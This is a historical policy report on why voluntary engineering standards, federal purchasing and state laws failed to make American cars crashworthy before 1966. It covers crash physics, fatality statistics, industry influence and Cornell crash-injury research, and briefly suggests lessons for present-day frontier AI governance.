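# Why Voluntary Standards, Government Purchasing and State Laws Failed to Make Cars Crashworthy Before 1966

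## Crashworthiness, the three routes and the five explanations

Crashworthiness is how well a car protects the people inside it in a crash. Until 9 September 1966, when President Lyndon Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act (the 1966 Act), no American law set general safety standards for the design of new cars. Before then, engineers wrote voluntary standards, government agencies put safety requirements into their orders for cars, and states passed equipment laws and later agreed to draft some of them jointly. These efforts achieved little. The federal evaluation *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies and Associated Federal Motor Vehicle Safety* (Kahane, 2015) found that the earliest safety technologies did not spread widely through production vehicles until the mid-to-late 1960s.

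Why the other means failed still matters because, since 2023, the United States has relied on a similar mixture of company commitments and state laws for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Whether the history of car safety applies to AI depends on which explanation of the failure is right.

### The second collision

When a car hits something and begins to stop, the people inside keep moving at the old speed until something stops them. Without a belt, that is usually the steering column, the windshield or the instrument panel. This impact of an occupant against the inside of the car is called the second collision. The phrase had reached ordinary news reports by June 1966, when the New Zealand Press Association's *Safer-Car Legislation In U.S* used it to explain the purpose of the Senate's bill.

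A 1961 pamphlet by the American Automobile Association, the motorists' club, explains the physics of stopping. (The pamphlet appears in the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Automobile Seat Belt Standards* (1962), the record of a hearing on a seat-belt bill.) If a body moving at speed v slows at a constant rate to a stop over a distance d, its deceleration is v²/2d, so halving the distance doubles the force. Engineers express the deceleration in g, where 1 g means a stopping force equal to the body's weight.

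If a car hits something at 30 mph, or 44 feet per second, and stops over a foot and a half as its front end crumples, it decelerates at about 20 g. A 150-pound passenger whose belt holds them to the seat stops over the same distance, under an average force of 3,000 pounds. An unbelted passenger keeps moving forward and may not reach the instrument panel until the car has stopped. The panel gives perhaps two inches, a ninth of the belted passenger's stopping distance, so the average force is nine times as great, 27,000 pounds, or 180 g.

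These figures are averages, but according to the pamphlet, people in real crashes do not slow down evenly and the peak may be several times higher. The figures are therefore more useful for comparison than for predicting injury. Nave's *Non-Stretching Seatbelt*, a modern classroom version, assumes a smaller difference in stopping distance and gets a ratio of about five. Nobody can brace against such a crash, because at 30 mph the time from impact to full stop is about a tenth of a second, according to the Montana Department of Transportation.

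The pamphlet draws several design conclusions from this. Designers can lengthen the stopping distance by tying the person to the car or by covering the interior with material that gives. They can also spread the force over more of the person's body, which is why a broad padded panel does less harm than a knob or the end of a steering column. The car itself has to keep its shape and its doors have to stay shut, or the occupant will be crushed or thrown onto the road.

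Belts, door locks and padding change what a crash does to people, whereas better brakes, driver training and wider roads can prevent the crash itself. Ralph Nader, the lawyer whose 1965 book attacked the carmakers, made this distinction before a Senate subcommittee in February 1966. *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021) quotes his testimony, in which he called the crashworthy car a "second line of defense" for people who had made a mistake, were looking out of the window or were drunk. The distinction is central to much of this history because, even if drivers cause most crashes, that doesn't justify leaving a sharp knob on the dashboard.

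### The three routes

Committees of the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), a professional body, wrote most of the industry's voluntary technical standards. The Automobile Manufacturers Association (AMA), the industry's trade body, represented carmakers before Congress.

The US government's purchasing standards came from the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that buys its cars. Like any large customer, the GSA could write safety features into its specifications. By August 1962, the Commerce Department had installed seat belts meeting the GSA standard in 1,018 of its vehicles.

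State laws traditionally regulated vehicle equipment. Because each of the fifty legislatures could set different rules, states formed the Vehicle Equipment Safety Commission (VESC) under an interstate compact, a formal agreement among states, to draft common rules.

The three routes were linked. In 1961 North Carolina and Pennsylvania required seat belts to meet SAE standards, and officials in Arizona, Colorado, Indiana and Oregon told buyers to look for belts that met SAE or GSA specifications. A weakness in an SAE standard could therefore become part of a state's law. The Commerce Department told the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce in 1962 that industries, standards groups and federal agencies settled most automotive standards cooperatively, without federal legislation.

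### The death toll

The Federal Highway Administration's table *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026) gives deaths and miles driven for every year since 1900. The death rate is deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, which accounts for the growth of traffic.

| Year | Deaths | Vehicle miles (billions) | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 38,142 | 334 | 11.43 |
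| 1946 | 31,874 | 341 | 9.35 |
| 1950 | 33,186 | 458 | 7.24 |
| 1951 | 35,309 | 491 | 7.19 |
| 1952 | 36,088 | 514 | 7.03 |
| 1953 | 36,190 | 544 | 6.65 |
| 1954 | 33,890 | 562 | 6.03 |
| 1955 | 36,688 | 606 | 6.06 |
| 1956 | 37,965 | 628 | 6.05 |
| 1957 | 36,932 | 645 | 5.73 |
| 1958 | 35,331 | 665 | 5.32 |
| 1959 | 36,223 | 700 | 5.17 |
| 1960 | 36,399 | 719 | 5.06 |
| 1961 | 36,285 | 737 | 4.92 |
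| 1962 | 38,980 | 767 | 5.08 |
| 1963 | 41,723 | 805 | 5.18 |
| 1964 | 45,645 | 846 | 5.39 |
| 1965 | 47,089 | 888 | 5.30 |

Through the 1950s, annual road deaths stayed between 33,000 and 38,000 while traffic grew by half, so deaths per mile kept falling. People could cite this decline as evidence that existing policy was working. That argument became harder to make after 1961, as deaths rose by 30 percent in four years while miles driven rose by 20 percent, leaving deaths per mile higher than in 1961.

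People at the time quoted higher figures. Weingroff's *President Dwight D Eisenhower and the Federal Role in Highway Safety* follows the magazine of the National Safety Council, a private safety organisation, in giving 39,969 deaths for 1941 and 33,500 for 1946, with rates of 12 and 9.8. Both death counts are about 5 percent above FHWA's. Much of the gap is probably due to different definitions. The National Safety Council now counts deaths within a year of the crash, including those off public roads, whereas the federal count covers only traffic crashes and deaths within 30 days. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Motor Vehicle Safety Data* (2012) explains that federal statisticians later adjusted the older figures to the 30-day rule. Its totals match FHWA's for 1960 and 1965 but are about 2 percent lower for 1970, so small changes across the late 1960s are somewhat uncertain. From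 here on, death counts and rates are FHWA's unless the sentence names another source.

A more serious limit is that the series cannot show whether cars were getting safer. It includes pedestrians and cyclists. Kahane counts 28,183 deaths among occupants of cars and light trucks in 1960, a little over three-quarters of the total. He also estimates how much vehicles themselves contributed to the change in risk, using an index set at 100 for the average vehicle on the road in 1955. By 1960 the index had fallen only to 99.6, while the death rate per mile had fallen by about a sixth. Nearly all of that improvement must have come from factors other than the safety technologies Kahane measures, such as roads, medicine, and changes in who was driving and where. The index could miss small design changes that nobody later evaluated, but it would take a great many of them to explain the difference.

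### What counts as failure

Because the death rate is not a suitable measure, this report judges failure by the cars. Failure means that a protective feature was publicly known but ordinary new cars went for years without it as standard equipment. Readers can look up a date for each part of this definition.

In February 1955, the American College of Surgeons passed a resolution asking carmakers for several crashworthiness features: doors that would not open on impact, seats and cushions that would stay in place, energy-absorbing interiors, and belts or other restraints that could withstand at least 20 g.

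Belts are the easiest item to follow. According to Kahane, factory-installed lap belts became an option on some cars in 1956. Five years later, 3.3 percent of the 757,164 vehicles checked in a national programme had belts. The five major manufacturers then agreed to put anchorages, the points to which a belt attaches, in all their 1962 models. But in June 1962, seven years after the surgeons' resolution, the American Medical Association was still asking for the belts themselves as standard equipment.

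The record on door locks is slightly better. Kahane dates their improvement in cars to model years 1962 to 1968, so the change began seven years after 1955 and was complete after thirteen, but it began well before the 1966 Act. The three routes therefore produced some improvement, but only after long delays and with partial adoption.

This measure is difficult to apply to energy-absorbing interiors. No one can tell whether a car has one until someone specifies how much energy it must absorb, at which points and in what test. A feature can be known in principle for years without a standard for checking cars. The explanations differ partly on whether that counts as ignorance or neglect.

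### Five explanations, and how to test them

Weingroff describes three old "truths" that had lost credibility by 1966: that highway safety was a state responsibility, that drivers could learn or be persuaded to drive safely, and that the car industry should set its own rules. Three of the five explanations roughly match these, and the other two concern evidence and penalties.

Driver-focused framing means attributing crashes and injuries to driver behaviour, so that remedies target drivers rather than cars. The Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022) says that car companies had long blamed drivers and road conditions, and that the states had yielded to this claim. The framing was weaker in some places than others. The Automobile Association's pamphlet makes the full case for protective interiors, and also notes that the Association had taken no direct stand on belts.

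The weak crash data explanation is that nobody could show which parts of a car hurt people, or how much a given change would help. In June 1955 the American Medical Association asked that accident reports record whether cars had seat belts and whether anyone was wearing them, which suggests that reports commonly left this out. Crash experiments had supplied some of the missing data since the 1940s, but according to this explanation they were not enough to settle the argument.

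Industry dominated standard-setting, in that the companies that would pay for a feature had the main say in whether a standard required it. Even when the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce considered a federal seat belt standard in 1962, James Williams of the Bureau of Public Roads expected to base it on the existing SAE and GSA standards, in consultation with the industry.

Fragmented jurisdiction means that many authorities set different rules and each has little power. In August 1961 Connecticut required seat belts to withstand a loop load of 4,000 pounds, and Michigan set an assembly strength of 3,000 pounds. North Dakota recommended 4,000 pounds but required nothing.

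Lack of enforcement is the simplest of the five explanations, since a carmaker that ignored a standard faced no penalty. Laws can lack enforcement too. The 1962 belt bill carried fines of up to $1,000 and up to a year in prison, yet Williams told the committee that it gave his department no enforcement duty and would need no extra staff.

Each explanation gains support if the failure appears where its cause is present and ends when that cause is removed, and loses support if the failure continues without it.

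The 1966 Act is the most obvious case to apply the test to, but the least informative, because it introduced mandatory standards, national coverage and a federal agency to set them all at once. If cars improved afterwards, that fits industry dominance, fragmentation and lack of enforcement about equally well. The differences among the three routes before 1966 are more useful. SAE issued one national set of standards, so fragmentation among states cannot be the whole reason its standards fell short. A state could attach legal penalties to its rules but could not set rules for the other forty-nine. GSA was a single buyer that could refuse any car that missed its specification, so it offers the best evidence of what happens when a standard is enforced.

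The causes also reinforce one another. Officials who believe that drivers are the problem will not ask the police to record what the passenger's head hit. Nader argued that the car and insurance industries financed the safety groups that kept attention on drivers. If he was right, industry influence was partly responsible for that focus. An explanation that fails the test for a sufficient cause may still identify a necessary one.

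Some rival accounts do not rely on any of the five explanations. The carmakers argued that buyers did not want safety. Ford marketed a package of safety features in 1956, but according to Weingroff, the model did not sell and the industry stopped using safety to sell cars. This account has some merit for seat belts, since people must choose to wear them. Kidd reports in *Seat belts* that only 14 percent of front-seat occupants wore them in 1983, long after the law required cars to have them. The account explains door locks much less well, because they protect people who never think about them.

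Another rival explanation is that the technology was not ready. This is hard to believe of seat belts, which came from aircraft and were already on sale. It is a serious possibility for steering columns and interiors, where the answer depends on what crash researchers had shown and when.

The last explanation is that a mandate lacked political support until 1966, when Congress acted because deaths were climbing and a scandal had embarrassed General Motors. That may well explain why the mandate came when it did, but it doesn't explain why voluntary standards, government purchasing and state laws had achieved so little before then.

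## 1924 to 1961: Traffic safety as a problem of drivers

In 1924 and 1926 Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, held national conferences on highway safety. They were privately funded, according to Nader's 1965 book, which Weingroff quotes. The delegates recommended better statistics, education, public relations, traffic control and a model vehicle code for the states. In Nader's reading, they assumed that cars and roads were already about as good as existing technology allowed, and therefore that careless or incompetent drivers caused crashes.

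The movement that grew out of these conferences had a slogan, "the three E's": enforcement, education and engineering. Nader wrote that the public came to understand the first two as meaning the motorist and the third as meaning the highway, though engineering could also have included the car. Nader was a hostile source, but later accounts agree with him on this point. UNC's *History of Traffic Safety Paradigms in the United States*, a university summary of work by the historian Peter Norton, lists reckless drivers, "jaywalkers" and poorly designed roads as the main culprits of the 1920s to the 1960s.

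### The Action Program

Road deaths rose quickly once wartime petrol rationing ended, and in May 1946 President Harry Truman brought 2,000 officials, traffic engineers and civic leaders to Washington. He had good reason to complain about drivers, since anyone in his home state of Missouri could buy a driving licence at the drugstore for 25 cents. As a senator he had tried to set federal requirements for drivers, but the House rejected his bill to protect the states' control of their roads.

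The conference produced an Action Program, which another conference revised in 1949. The program called for uniform traffic laws, better accident reports, safety lessons in schools, steady enforcement, engineering to remove hazards and control traffic, sound licensing and vehicle inspection, and publicity. It did not call for changes in the design of new cars. Vehicle inspection came closest, but it only checks whether a car still works as its maker built it.

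Nader traced the programme to the Automotive Safety Foundation, which four car executives had founded in 1937. The foundation had promoted a similar programme to the states. If Nader was right, the national policy began as an industry proposal.

The 1949 delegates wanted to cut the death rate by 40 percent in three years, to 5 per 100 million vehicle miles. The rate in 1952 was 7.03, and it did not fall below 5 until 1961. General Philip Fleming, who chaired the conferences, had already attributed disappointing results to the programme's "uneven application" and said the programme itself was sound. By that reasoning, any death toll could be blamed on how the programme was applied. A fair test would have compared towns that adopted the programme with towns that did not. Nader wrote that nobody had published such a comparison, and that unpublished work by the National Safety Council's staff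 had given negative or inconclusive results.

### The President's Committee for Traffic Safety

President Dwight Eisenhower held his own conference in February 1954 and told its 3,000 delegates that the key was public opinion. Two months later he set up a committee to keep their enthusiasm going. Harlow Curtice, the president of General Motors, chaired it. The other founding members represented labour, farming, the press, women, local safety groups and public officials. Light Yost, also of GM, was its secretary. William Bethea ran the staff, and Curtice found private money for Bethea's salary and expenses.

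The Committee could not order anyone to act. It encouraged citizens' groups in each town, which would then support local officials in carrying out the Action Program. In June 1955 its director reported that only 114 of the 1,399 communities with more than 10,000 people had an effective safety organisation.

In January 1960 Eisenhower gave the Committee formal status by executive order and told the Secretary of Commerce to supply it with offices, staff and equipment. The Bureau of Public Roads, the Commerce Department's highway agency, had been supplying these informally for years. Nader reported that the Committee's two senior staff in the early 1960s worked in government offices and instructed civil servants, but were paid by a private, tax-exempt organisation with almost the same name as the Committee. The Automotive Safety Foundation and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, founded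 in 1959, funded most of their salaries. The arrangement cost about $50,000 a year.

According to Nader, senior Commerce officials tried to dissolve or curb the Committee. They objected that private groups were directing a body that looked like part of the government, and that it gave the public a false impression of federal activity. Commerce Secretary Luther Hodges sent the White House a draft order on the Committee in January 1964, but by then its chairman, the newspaper publisher William Randolph Hearst Jr., had persuaded President Johnson to keep it.

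Bethea, who had run the staff until 1961, gave Nader his most damaging evidence. He said he left when he realised that "nothing effective could be done". He described the members as public relations men who were hostile to the federal government, and added, "They never want to talk about the vehicle, which is the primary bugaboo."

Bethea made this claim after he had left, and it was reported by a campaigner. He had been more positive in public, telling the *New York Herald-Tribune* in 1961 that the Committee had become "a lot more sophisticated", according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Chapter 3* (2024). "Never" is also too strong. In August 1959 Hearst issued a list of nine "indispensable factors" in traffic safety, the ninth of which was better vehicle design, including more protection for occupants. Experts who met with the Committee at the end of Eisenhower's term recommended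 restraints and interiors that absorbed more energy.

By 1961 the Committee's lists included the car, but the Committee could do little about it. The 1960 order directed the Committee towards states, communities and citizens' groups, and persuading a town to organise a safety council put no pressure on carmakers.

### Safe Driving Day

The Committee's best-known project was Safe Driving Day, when the whole country would try to go 24 hours without a traffic accident. Governors issued proclamations, and Eisenhower appealed to the public in a filmed message.

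On 15 December 1954, the first Safe Driving Day, 51 people died and 966 were hurt in 3,935 crashes. On the comparable Wednesday in 1953, 60 people died and 1,807 were hurt in 4,907 crashes. According to the National Safety Council's magazine, the same reduction in deaths, kept up all year, would have saved more than 6,000 lives.

A difference of nine deaths is too small to support that calculation. When the usual toll is around 60, two ordinary days can easily differ by ten. Chance alone is unlikely to have cut injuries by nearly half, though. Weather or incomplete reporting may have contributed, and people may also have driven more carefully for a day. If so, they did not keep it up. On the second Safe Driving Day, 1 December 1955, 89 people died, against 81 on the comparable day a year earlier, and deaths for the whole month rose 12 percent.

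After this failure, safety officials turned to other ways of improving drivers. Goley Sontheimer, safety director of the American Trucking Associations, blamed public apathy and called for stricter licensing. He thought that at least 20 million of the country's 70 million drivers would probably fail a skill test. Bethea later called the day a "gimmick". The Committee dropped it partly because it feared the publicity was distracting people from the "balanced program", meaning the usual mixture of laws, policing, education and roads.

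The National Safety Council's next campaign, "Back the Attack on Traffic Accidents", drew on its study of 501 fatal accidents over Christmas 1955. According to the Federal Highway Administration, the study identified speed, drinking, darkness and pedestrian errors as the main factors. These factors help explain why crashes happen, but they don't show what the 564 victims struck or whether a stronger door latch would have saved some of them. The view of traffic safety as a problem of drivers had shaped the evidence, so the evidence seemed to confirm that view.

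### The case for concentrating on drivers and roads

A reasonable person in the 1950s could still have supported this approach. Deaths per mile fell by more than half between 1941 and 1960. The Council calculated that at the 1937 death rate, 92,600 people would have died on the roads in 1956, instead of about 40,000. Some licensed drivers were also unfit to drive. Truman told the 1949 conference that the District of Columbia had found four who could barely see.

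The evidence for better roads was even stronger. In 1958 there were 7.3 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles on rural roads, but only 2.8 on turnpikes, the toll roads that traffic could enter and leave only at set points. The comparison is crude, because turnpikes carried different trips and perhaps different drivers. But the gap is large, and an obvious reason for it is that a divided road without crossings gives people fewer chances to hit each other.

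John Gordon, the president of General Motors, defended the traditional focus on drivers before the National Safety Congress in October 1961. He complained of "self-styled experts" who believed that cars could be "virtually foolproof and crashproof" and who wanted federal regulation of their design. He called giving up on teaching drivers and relying on making collisions harmless "a perplexing combination of defeatism and wishful thinking".

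Few people held the view he was attacking. His critics were asking for padding, belts and better steering wheels, which would make some crashes survivable but none harmless. It was also possible to teach drivers and pad dashboards at the same time. A better argument for preventing crashes is that it also protects pedestrians, who gain nothing from a padded dashboard.

### Moynihan, Haddon and the public-health view

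The best reply to Gordon had appeared two years before he spoke, in Daniel Patrick Moynihan's article "Epidemic on the Highways", published in the magazine *The Reporter* in April 1959. Moynihan, later a US senator, had chaired a traffic safety committee in the New York governor's office. He denied that the falling death rate showed that safety campaigns worked. He thought the rate was more likely falling because doctors had become better at keeping injured people alive. In New York the injury rate was rising even as the death rate fell.

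Nader later also objected that Americans' chance of dying on the road in a given year had barely changed. Traffic deaths per 100,000 people were 26.1 in 1940, 23.0 in 1950 and 24.9 in 1964. Deaths per mile halved over the same period, so Americans could drive farther for the same risk. Both rates are legitimate, but neither can isolate the effect of a safety campaign.

Moynihan's main argument was that improving drivers meant changing the behaviour of 80 million people, while perhaps a dozen people decided how American cars were built. He compared appeals for careful driving to fighting typhoid by asking every family to boil its own water. Boiling might help a family that did it, but no health department would rely on every family doing so.

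He was also sceptical of the campaign against speeding, since two-thirds of road deaths occurred at under 50 mph. Much driving takes place at those speeds, so the statistic does not show that speed is harmless. It is more relevant to car design, because the interior is more likely to save someone in a slower crash.

This view drew on epidemiology, the study of disease in populations. Epidemiologists look at the person who falls ill, the agent that carries the disease and the environment in which it spreads, and they act on whichever is easiest to change. Moynihan treated the driver as the person, the car as the agent and the highway as the environment. The doctors he met in New York had instinctively turned their attention from drivers to car design.

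William Haddon, a physician, developed this reasoning further. Weingroff notes that he also had a public health degree from Harvard, and that Johnson chose him in 1966 to run the new federal safety programmes. In Haddon's account, the agent of injury is the energy that the moving car delivers to the body. An injury therefore has a chain of causes, and the first may not be the best one to address. A better steering column could save both a drunk driver who hit a tree and a sober one who skidded on ice.

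Researchers at the Bureau of Public Roads found, in Nader's summary, that most accidents involved "average, normally responsible drivers" working near the limits of their ability. Stricter licensing might have worked if a small group of bad drivers had caused most crashes, but keeping these drivers off the road would have meant taking away nearly everybody's licence.

Moynihan quoted a physician, C. Hunter Shelden, who estimated that removing the hazards inside cars would prevent 75 percent of deaths, or 28,500 a year. That estimate was too high, since it slightly exceeds Kahane's count of all the car and light truck occupants who died in 1960. Moynihan also cited a Cornell University estimate that seat belts alone could save 5,500 lives, which is much easier to believe and was still about a seventh of the annual toll.

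### Did the framing block action on cars?

Historians' accounts differ on whether carmakers and officials neglected the safety of the car itself because they sincerely believed that drivers were the problem, or whether that belief was mainly useful to companies that would have resisted safer designs anyway.

Peter Norton's *Four Paradigms* (2015) warns against judging one period's traffic safety by the standards of another. He proposes four approximate stages, "Safety First, Control, Crashworthiness, and Responsibility", and places the three E's in the second. On this view, Truman's delegates were working on the problem as their generation understood it rather than avoiding the subject of the car. That seems fair for 1946, but it is a weaker defence of the late 1950s, because the surgeons had published their list of protective features in February 1955 and the ideas were by then available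 to everyone in the field.

Vinsel (2018), in *Safe Driving Depends on the Man at the Wheel*, describes early car safety as a market with many buyers and sellers of solutions, and studies the psychologists who worked in it between 1920 and 1955. If these psychologists had their own reasons to study the driver, carmakers need not have invented the idea that safety was a problem of drivers. Vinsel's later book suggests that people also questioned the car. According to the summary in New Books Network's *Lee Vinsel, "Moving Violations"*, he argues that voluntary associations and governments had always seen the automobile as a risk that needed to be controlled.

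Jameson Wetmore's *Redefining Risks and Redistributing Responsibilities* (2004) makes the distinction between belief and interest seem less clear. He argues that in the 1960s dispute over preventing crashes or protecting people in them, whoever controlled the definition of the risk had an advantage in deciding the remedy and who was responsible for it. That would explain why GM would want to lead a committee with no formal powers. Even though the Committee could not block regulation of cars, it could help define traffic safety so that the question of regulating them seldom came up.

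In *A Short History of Automotive Safety Program Management, 1900-1970*, an account from the engineers' own society, Lundstrom (1970) instead attributes the limited success of voluntary cooperation to a lack of money, too little knowledge of the problem and the division of the work among states and cities. These were real handicaps for road and driver programmes, but they are less convincing as reasons why a company the size of General Motors left belts out of its cars.

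People with no cars to sell also believed that traffic safety was a problem of drivers, which supports the view that sincere belief was the obstacle to safer cars. Truman had no stake in protecting Detroit, and he spoke with obvious conviction about carelessness and bad licensing. But sincere belief does not easily explain the carmakers' behavior, because they applied the belief inconsistently. Kenneth Stonex, a GM research official, cleared fixed objects from within 100 feet of the pavement at the company's proving ground so that a driver who left the road would probably survive. He wanted public roads to follow the same design. This applied Haddon's reasoning to the roadside, that people will make mistakes and designers should remove what kills them when they do. Nader pointed out that the public would pay for the roads. GM would have had to pay for changes to its cars, and its president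 called much the same idea defeatism when it was applied to them.

Nader's example shows that people at GM understood the argument for forgiving design well before the company accepted it for cars. But he chose the example because it hurt GM, and one engineer's project doesn't prove what the company's motives were.

The National Safety Council's position is harder to determine. In 1958 Moynihan's New York committee asked it to rate cars' safety features in its annual inventory of traffic safety work, and the Council replied that this was against its policy. Yet its magazine had described the safety features of the 1956 and 1957 models approvingly, while telling readers both times that the real solution lay with the individual. The Council may have been deferring to the industry, or simply continuing its decades-old habit of urging people to drive carefully.

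The habit of blaming drivers explains the behaviour of governments better than that of carmakers. Even without it, carmakers would still have faced the cost of new parts and feared losing sales, which is enough to explain much of their delay. Presidents and state legislators had neither concern and could have demanded safer cars, but most did not think to because they assumed that drivers were the problem. Two of the three routes to safer cars, government purchasing and state law, depended on such officials.

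## 1942 to 1965: What crash research showed and what crash records could not

While officials concentrated on drivers, a few researchers studied what crashes did to the people inside, first in aircraft and then in cars. By the mid-1950s they understood the main principles of crashworthiness and had a growing collection of records from real crashes. Yet General Motors' safety engineer, Howard Gandelot, told a reporter in those years that his company was still waiting to find out whether seat belts were any good. "Nobody knows", he said, according to Ronan's *Seat Belts: 1949-1956* (1979), a history written for the federal safety regulator. Gandelot was ignoring a good deal of research, but the statistics on belts in cars were limited.

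### Falls, sleds and crashed cars

Hugh De Haven was a cadet in the Canadian Royal Flying Corps when another training plane hit his in 1917. He was the only survivor. Ramsey (2015), in *Hugh De Haven (1895-1980)*, recounts that De Haven spent the rest of his service collecting the bodies of other airmen and came to believe that engineers could have prevented many of the injuries he saw. In the 1930s he began clipping newspaper reports of people who had survived long falls and calculated the forces on their bodies.

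He published eight cases in the journal *War Medicine* in 1942. Guru Madhavan describes one of them in a book extract on Scroll.in. A woman of 27 jumped from a seventh-floor window, broke through a pine-board roof and landed on her head at 40 mph. She survived with a cut scalp, grazes and a fractured neck vertebra.

De Haven concluded that the body could briefly tolerate 200 g if the force acted across its length, as it does on someone who lands flat. A person stopping from 40 mph at 200 g travels a little over three inches. The unbelted passenger in the Automobile Association's example would average 180 g, which is below that limit, but would still be in great danger because the instrument panel would concentrate the force on the head or chest. De Haven argued that designers could change both the stopping distance and the area over which the force was spread. Nader's *Head Knocker/Hugh DeHaven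 and Collision Safety* quotes him as saying that a fall on ice put more force on the head than hitting, at 50 mph, a surface that gave five or six inches.

A collection of survivors can show what forces a body can withstand, but not how often people survive them. De Haven also had to estimate the forces afterward. Researchers for the FAA, the federal aviation agency, later collected about 12,000 falls and selected 137 survivors of falls of up to 275 feet to examine. They confirmed that people had lived through greater forces than experts thought tolerable.

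From 1947 the Air Force used rocket sleds to measure the forces of sudden stops directly and study their effects on the body. It found that a person in a belt and harness could take up to 4,870 pounds of force without injury. For someone weighing 150 pounds, that is about 32 g, well above the 20 g of a 30 mph crash. The result does not apply directly to the car belts then on sale, which crossed only the lap and left the head and chest free to swing forward.

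John Stapp, the Air Force medical researcher best known for the sled work, tested animals and people (Albaum, *Safety Sells*, 2005). He later ran the service's research on car crashes, which interested the Air Force because they were the main reason its people went to hospital.

Stapp's programme also paid for crash tests at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where Derwyn Severy and his colleagues crashed cars fitted with instruments. Engineers could then study the car's collision and the second collision together. Chrysler's engineering vice-president, James Zeder, named UCLA's work among the research that persuaded his company to offer seat belts in 1955.

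Test crashes had limits too. John Garrett, an analyst at Cornell University, pointed out that a rollover is hard to repeat exactly and that damage to a dummy is hard to translate into human injury. Researchers also needed records of real crashes to learn which kinds were common on the road, because tests could not show this.

### The Cornell programme

De Haven directed a crash injury project at Cornell's medical college from March 1942, at first studying aircraft. The work on cars owed much to Sergeant Elmer Paul of the Indiana State Police, who in 1949 had officers record in detail how people had received fatal injuries in crashes they might have survived. A 1952 report on the Indiana data linked most fatal rural crashes to people being ejected from the car. Among people who stayed inside, most deaths came from hitting the doors, steering assembly or windshield.

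In 1953 Cornell built a larger programme on this model, Automotive Crash Injury Research, which started in selected counties of Indiana, Maryland and North Carolina. Police in chosen districts filled in a special form and took photographs whenever a crash injured someone in a car. The doctors who examined the injured supplied the medical details, and Cornell's staff coded everything onto punched cards. By 1956 the programme covered 14 states and the city of Minneapolis.

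The armed forces and the National Institutes of Health paid for much of this work. In 1955 Ford offered a large grant, but the programme's new director, John Moore, refused to take money from only one company because it might make his findings look biased. Ford's safety engineer then arranged for him to ask the other two big carmakers. Chrysler matched Ford's grant, and the two companies gave a total of $600,000 from 1955 through 1957, half the programme's budget.

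GM, the company that complained most about the lack of evidence, refused to help pay for collecting it. Moore appealed as far as GM's president, Harlow Curtice, who was then chairing the President's Committee for Traffic Safety, but Curtice would not reverse the decision. GM contributed nothing for at least two years and began to do so only in 1957 or 1958.

### Ejection, door locks and belts

People thrown from a car in a crash were more likely to die than those who stayed inside, though many motorists believed that being thrown clear was safer. *Ejection and Automobile Fatalities*, a 1958 Cornell paper by Tourin, examined 3,261 cars carrying 7,337 people. Of those who went out through a door that had burst open, 12.1 percent died, compared with 2.5 percent of those who stayed inside.

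Tourin explained that violent crashes open more doors and also kill more of the people who stay inside, so it was wrong to conclude that better doors could save four out of five of the ejected people who died. He therefore compared people in the same seat and in crashes of similar severity. In moderately severe crashes, for example, 14 of the 115 right-hand front-seat passengers who were ejected died, compared with 6 of the 578 who stayed in the car. If the ejected passengers had died at the same rate as those who stayed inside, about one of the 115 would have died.

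Across all the groups, Tourin estimated that 53 of the ejected people would have died if they had stayed inside, compared with the 121 who actually died. Keeping everybody inside would have prevented 68 of the sample's 268 deaths, or 25 percent. That may be somewhat high, because he had only five grades of severity and doors probably opened most often in the worst crashes within each grade. Cornell estimated that preventing ejection by any means would save about 5,500 lives a year nationwide. Moynihan used the same figure for seat belts.

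By then carmakers had changed the locks. The old ones resisted vertical and sideways forces, but a twisting car body could pull the latch forwards or backwards off the part that held it. Starting with the 1956 models, manufacturers added a metal lip to prevent this. In *Evaluation of Effectiveness of Door Locks on Pre-1956 and Post-1955 Automobiles* (1962), Garrett compared 8,606 older cars with 5,529 newer ones. After he adjusted for differences in the crashes, front doors opened 33 percent less often in the newer cars, ejections were 40 percent lower, and dangerous or fatal injuries among all occupants were 12 percent lower.

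The new locks worked best in milder crashes, so the people still thrown out of newer cars had worse injuries on average. Even so, Garrett estimated that 1,800 fewer people would die each year if every car had the new locks, and that perhaps 800 were already surviving because of them.

This was quick for the period. Cornell published its first report on ejection in December 1954, and the modified locks were on sale within about a year, well before the improvement that Kahane dates to 1962 to 1968. It helped that the fault lay in one cheap part and that researchers could count how often it failed. Cornell may not deserve all the credit, though, because Ford's engineers had told their management about the need for better door locks in February 1954.

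Belts were harder to evaluate because so few people had them. In a 1960 study with California, Cornell found that belts reduced major and fatal injuries by about 35 percent, with perhaps two-thirds of the benefit coming from fewer ejections. But only about 3 percent of the 54,000 crashed vehicles in the California data, or some 1,600, had belts. Only about a third of the people who could have worn one did so, probably little more than a thousand people. Sceptics could refuse to fit belts until the evidence was better, but with so few belted cars it could not improve much.

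In 1955, Ford researchers got around part of this problem by matching 81 crashed cars with belts to 81 without, by make, weight, year, seating position, speed and type of crash. Injuries of any degree were about 60 percent lower with belts. That figure is rough because there were so few pairs, but the design was sound, and Ford thought the result good enough to start offering belts.

There was less progress on steering columns. The police and Cornell data showed early on that the columns were injuring people, but not how to prevent the injuries. Ford wanted an energy-absorbing column for its 1956 cars, but its engineers had not perfected one in time, so the company fitted a deeply dished steering wheel instead.

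### What the records left out

Cornell's published results on door locks did not compare car makes. Garrett noted that each manufacturer's lock was different but gave a single result for all of them. A buyer could learn that newer locks were better than older ones, but not whether a Ford's doors were more likely to stay shut than a Chevrolet's.

Small numbers are a weak explanation in this case. GM and Ford together made most American cars, so each probably accounted for well over a thousand of Garrett's 5,529 newer ones. If front doors opened in roughly 30 percent of them, samples of that size would be large enough to detect a difference of four or five percentage points between the two companies. Cornell also depended on carmakers for money, which gave it a reason to avoid embarrassing any of them, but it is unclear whether that influenced what it published.

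Deaths would have been difficult to compare across makes. To say that one model is more dangerous than another, researchers need to know each model's exposure, meaning how many miles people drive it, on what roads and at what speeds. Police reports describe only the cars that crash. A model popular with young men might have a bad record even if its maker had designed it well.

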